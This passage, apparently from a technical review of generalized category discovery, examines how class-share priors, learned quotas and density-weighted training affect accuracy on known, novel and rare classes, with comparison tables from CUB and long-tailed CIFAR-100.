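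Setting the known share to 0.52 also gives higher overall accuracy than using the true share of 0.35. Wang and colleagues suggest that a slightly wrong share may make training more robust, but they don't report how much results vary between runs, so part of the 1.7-point lead could be chance. A simpler explanation is that the true share need not maximise accuracy when novel classes are harder to tell apart than known ones. Suppose the classifier names the right species for 80% of known specimens that it recognises as known, and for 55% of novel specimens that it recognises as novel. If a specimen has a 45% chance of being known, a known species is the right answer with probability 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, and a novel one with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30. The known species is the better guess even though the specimen is probably novel. In such cases, a classifier that maximises accuracy will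 assign more images to known classes than belong there.

Accuracy and correct proportions are thus different goals. Biologists who want to sort individual cells could tune the target share for accuracy, using stand-ins for the novel types. If they want to know how many of the cells are novel, they need the true share. Training to a target of 0.63 would build the error into the counts, and they could not detect it by checking that accuracy was high.

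Misestimating the number of classes also causes error. On CUB, Wang and colleagues estimated 112 novel species instead of the true 100, which would lower the known share in the equal-size formula from 0.33 to 0.30. The two losses raised the overall accuracy of SimGCD with CLIP by 4.0 points with the true number, but lowered it by 0.4 points with the estimated number.

### When some classes are very rare

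The region-balance loss leaves the division within each group to the host method. This matters most on long-tailed data, where a few classes have many images and most have few. *Long-Tailed Learning for Generalized Category Discovery* (Hoang, 2025) estimates the whole class distribution during training.

The procedure first groups the features of all training images with a clustering method designed to protect small clusters, and uses the cluster sizes as an estimate $\tilde\pi$ of the class distribution. Sinkhorn-Knopp then needs quotas, but instead of using $\tilde\pi$ directly, Hoang trains a separate distribution $\pi$ with the loss

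$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k p_{i,k}h_{i,k}+400\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi),$$

where $h_i$ is the pseudo-label that the quotas $\pi$ produce for image $i$ and $p_i$ is the prediction. The first term rewards quotas whose pseudo-labels agree with the classifier, and the second keeps $\pi$ close to the cluster estimate.

In OwMatch without a prior, the predictions could shift the quotas anywhere. Here they can shift them only slightly. The first term lies between −1 and 0, so the divergence can't exceed 1/400 at the minimum of the loss, and $\pi$ can differ from $\tilde\pi$ by at most 3.5% of the images in total. That can still matter for rare classes. If class sizes fall exponentially across 100 classes, with the largest 100 times the size of the smallest, the rarest third of the classes together hold only about 3.5% of the images.

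Hoang compared three kinds of quota on a version of CIFAR-100 with that ratio, 80 known classes and 20 novel ones.

| Quotas | Known classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 66.9% | 58.7% |
| Cluster estimate | 72.0% | 67.5% |
| Learned | 74.5% | 73.8% |

Equal quotas are clearly worse, by a much larger margin than in TRSSL's experiments. But Hoang gets these figures by clustering the image features again at test time, not from the trained classifier's outputs, so the quotas affect the score only through the features they helped to train. The test set also has equal numbers of images per class, so the experiment doesn't check whether the learned distribution is right.

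All three rows also include a second stage of training, which is meant to identify images of rare classes by how sparse their surroundings are. For each image, it finds the five nearest neighbours and computes the average cosine similarity $s$ within this group of six. It then pulls the image towards the group's mean with a weight of $1-s$. An image in a dense region with $s=0.9$ gets a weight of 0.1, while one in a sparse region with $s=0.5$ gets 0.5.

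This stage raised accuracy on novel classes from 33.7% to 58.7% with equal quotas, and from 53.9% to 73.8% with learned ones. It therefore contributes at least as much as learning the quotas does. Alternatives that change the first stage were less effective. One, which schedules the temperature of the loss that compares image features, reached 69.7% on novel classes. The comparison somewhat favours the density weights, because they involve an extra stage of training.

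An image with few close neighbours in feature space does not necessarily belong to a rare class. Images of a common novel class may also be scattered if the network hasn't learned its features yet, as Cao and colleagues argued about novel classes in general. Giving these images more weight too could help close the gap between known and novel classes. Separate results for common and rare classes show how the problem of class rarity compares with that of novelty. BaCon, an earlier method for long-tailed data, also estimates class sizes by clustering.

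| Method | Common known | Rare known | Common novel | Rare novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimGCD | 71.1% | 34.6% | 32.9% | 15.5% |
| Clustering (Vaze and colleagues) | 75.9% | 52.9% | 41.9% | 49.8% |
| BaCon | 74.4% | 60.8% | 73.7% | 59.8% |
| Hoang's method | 80.9% | 69.2% | 79.6% | 68.8% |

SimGCD is about as accurate on common novel classes as on rare known ones, so lacking labels lowers its accuracy roughly as much as lacking images does. In the last two rows, the accuracy gap between known and novel classes has almost vanished, while accuracy is still 11 to 14 points lower on rare classes than on common ones. Clustering at test time can't explain the smaller gap between known and novel classes on its own, because the method of Vaze and colleagues also clusters and is still 34 points less accurate on common novel classes than on common known ones.
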